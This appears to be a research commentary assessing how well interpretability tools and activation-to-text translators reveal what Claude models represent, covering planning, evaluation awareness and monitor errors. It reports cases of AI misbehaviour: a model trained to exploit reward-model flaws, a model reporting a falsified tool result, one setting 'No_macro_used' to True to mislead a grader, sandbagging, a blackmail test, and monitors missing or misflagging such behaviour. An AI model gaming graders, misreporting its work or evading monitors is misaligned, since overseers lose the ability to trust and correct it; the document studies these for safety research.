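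The evidence about what activates these features is weaker. The researchers chose the labels by reading texts on which the features fire, and one of the "Texas" features fires on text about law and government in Texas. The experiments show that "Dallas" activates the group on this prompt, but not that other ways of indicating Texas would do the same. One could test whether the group tracks Texas with prompts that describe the state without naming any place in it, and with prompts about ranches and oil wells elsewhere.

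Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published cases are the successes, so the Dallas case shows that a production model can reason through an intermediate state, but not how often it does.

### A planned rhyme and a feature that was always on

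In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They did this at one token after another, and the predicted last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

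This is a good control, because the position shouldn't have mattered so much if adding the "green" direction simply made the word more likely everywhere. But the feature also fires on the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, so "planning to end the line with green" describes only what the feature does at that position. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the dictionary missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

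In another case, upstream and downstream evidence disagreed. The researchers studied a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training. The flaws included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to abrupt advice to vote or call the emergency services. On one prompt, inhibiting features labelled "reward-model biases" reduced mentions of the emergency number to 6% of 50 sampled answers and mentions of voting to zero. On another, inhibiting the features changed the model's answer for the best soup ingredient from chocolate to "vegetables".

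These effects match the label. Yet the features were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, including those where no such bias was relevant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that training had tied the biases to the assistant character. But someone who looked only at when the features fire would probably label them "assistant dialogue". The features can be used to control this model's behaviour, but they would be useless as a monitor because they would flag every conversation with the assistant.

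The soup example also shows that a flipped answer is weak evidence of a feature's usual importance. According to the diagram, ordinary recipe features contributed most of the support for "chocolate", and the bias features contributed weakly. Driving a weak contribution below zero can still change a one-word answer.

### Steering emotions

Anthropic has since included feature tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" and "avoiding suspicion". It also reports that positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased its destructive actions.

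It isn't obvious that steering towards "positive emotion" should increase destructive actions. A representation of contentment may make the model less careful. Or the direction may push the model towards short, fluent text, and the model may do harm because it deliberates less, regardless of the emotion. To separate these explanations, one could steer with a direction for brevity and with random directions of the same size. One could also hold the model's written deliberation fixed and check whether steering still increases destructive actions.

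It is just as unclear what emotion features respond to. A feature for contentment might respond to situations that would please someone, or only to cheerful words. Testing the feature on a text in which a character cheerfully describes a disaster would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Does the model take this for a test?

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) measured it in Claude Opus 4.6 by translating activations into text. The translation tool starts with two copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the recovered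 activation is close to the original.

For each transcript, the researchers translated the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's response into text. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of the 50 texts referred to being tested. They then tried to change this awareness.

The researchers first steered the model with vectors built from the difference between a prompt stating that the model is undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. On all six evaluations, the model's measured awareness of being tested rose when they added the vectors and fell when they subtracted them. In three further evaluations where the unsteered model was noticeably aware, subtracting more of the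 vectors also steadily reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested.

The experiment compared the steered model with the unsteered model, not with a model steered by random vectors of the same size. It may also be circular, because the vectors come from prompts about testing and are added at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. If the verbaliser mentions testing, it may be detecting the added vectors. That would show that it can detect such a signal, but not that its mentions of testing on ordinary transcripts are correct.

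In the second experiment, Claude rewrote the users' prompts in eleven evaluations to make them sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

This is a proper upstream test, but rewriting a prompt changes both whether it looks like a test and whether the model takes it for one, so the two can't be fully separated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to exclude texts that only described an exam's format or subject, and their grader agreed with two authors on 97% of 186 texts. It would still help to leave the exam question unchanged and add good evidence that a real student needs the answer. A measure of format should then stay high, while a measure of whether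 the model thinks it is being tested should fall.

Neither experiment measured how the awareness affects the model's behaviour, apart from what it writes about being tested. Newer system cards have the same gap. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 or more means that a language-model judge found internal readouts connecting the awareness to a concrete choice. But the card gives little or no information about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

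I think the objection is correct. The scoring rule includes a claim that the model's behaviour depends on its awareness of being tested, which a judge can't establish by reading a transcript and its readouts. Testing this claim requires suppressing that awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and counting how often the model misbehaves. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has studied this kind of suppression in Mythos Preview. Such a study also needs vectors for related concepts such as caution, because a less cautious model would misbehave more often even if it still recognised the test.

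### Errors in monitors

A monitor needs only upstream dependence, so it should be judged by how often it is wrong in actual use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of test awareness to 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The monitor had responded to the topic of testing, which is a cue that the model is being tested.

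They took this 4% as a rough noise level. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. The noise level is uncertain, though, because a true rate of 10% could easily give 2 out of 50. Counting a transcript as aware if any one of 50 texts mentions testing also magnifies small errors. If each text had a 0.1% chance of a false mention, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

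$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The researchers call this rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

The monitor also missed clear cases. One evaluation tests whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Here the monitor found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing. One reason is that the monitor sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. But even the texts produced from tokens right next to the model's remark about being tested didn't mention it.

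Deception is harder to check than evaluation awareness, because a statement counts as deceptive only if the model represents the truth and says something else. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The translated text referred to deception at the token where the model gave the answer but not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

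A deception monitor would have raised an alarm here, and it isn't clear that it should have. The text may reflect a conflict between two numbers, which usually accompanies a false report but can occur without one. One test would be to run the same rigged tool and have the model openly point out the disagreement. If the text still refers to deception, those references track the conflict rather than a false report.

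In another case, during training, Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True". The verbaliser's translation described an attempt to mislead a grader. That may be what was happening inside the model, but the verbaliser is also a language model and might have guessed it from the script, as any reader could.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples can also fail in new settings. The honesty direction failed on paraphrased questions, and Devbunova's first probe followed the exam format. Neither study used one of the largest commercial models, so the failure might be larger or smaller in those models.

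Even when a model is trained to answer questions about activations, its answers still depend on how the questions are worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbaliser in this way and tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Simple changes to the question shifted scores on their tests by up to 10% in either direction. One such system gave a confident but made-up reason for an answer about electronic locks, citing how memorable a brand name was. A question gives the system material for a plausible explanation, whereas the original verbaliser receives only the activation and a fixed instruction.

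### What would test a translation?

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into components. The team now focuses on safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. The Google DeepMind team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

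One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method that reads out concepts using Jacobians, which measure how later values respond to tiny changes in an activation. The readout is a single linear map at each layer, so there is less scope for fabrication than with a language model, but the output still needs filtering to remove spurious words.

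For the verbaliser, the difficulty starts with its training objective. Write $V(h)$ for the text it produces from an activation $h$, and $R$ for the reconstructor. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a text accurately describes an activation, so accurate reconstruction has to serve as a proxy. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. This shows that the text as a whole carries a lot of information, but not that any particular sentence in it is accurate.

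Many of the verbaliser's sentences are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable if they described general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether any given claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the prompt, where the facts are known, so claims about what the model is thinking could be more or less accurate.

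Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the translations causally. They returned to the poem about the carrot, translated Opus 4.6's activation at the line break, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference gave a steering direction:

$$\Delta = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text})$$

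When they added this direction at a length at least half that of the original activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, without steering, didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with a translator for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning.

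Because the edited text contained "mouse", the direction might just promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions said that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for a random odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text and steered at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the effect didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

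A random vector controls for the size of the intervention, but not for the possibility that any mention of penalties makes the model follow the user more closely. Changing the text to "odd numbers are penalised" would test this. The model should keep giving even numbers if it responds to the content of the sentence, but switch to odd ones if it responds to the general idea of a penalty.

The direction $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts, so it would be the same even if the activation contained nothing about the rabbit in the verbaliser's text. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into an effective direction, but it is only indirect evidence that the verbaliser's text describes the activation accurately.

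Researchers could test the reading by deleting one claim from the text, computing how the reconstruction changes, and subtracting the corresponding component from the real activation. If the claim is true and the model uses that information, its behaviour should change in the way one would expect from the claim. The false claims about prompts would be a useful control because researchers can identify them independently. If removing the direction for a false claim changes the model's behaviour just as much, the change seen after removing a true claim can't count as evidence for that claim.

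The verbaliser's output may also include information that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to audit a model with the same training to exploit reward-model flaws. That model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and the translated texts sometimes mentioned the study. Agents with access to the tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held information about the study. The missing test is to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku on the same prompts. If the output still mentions the Oxford study, that information is coming from the verbaliser.
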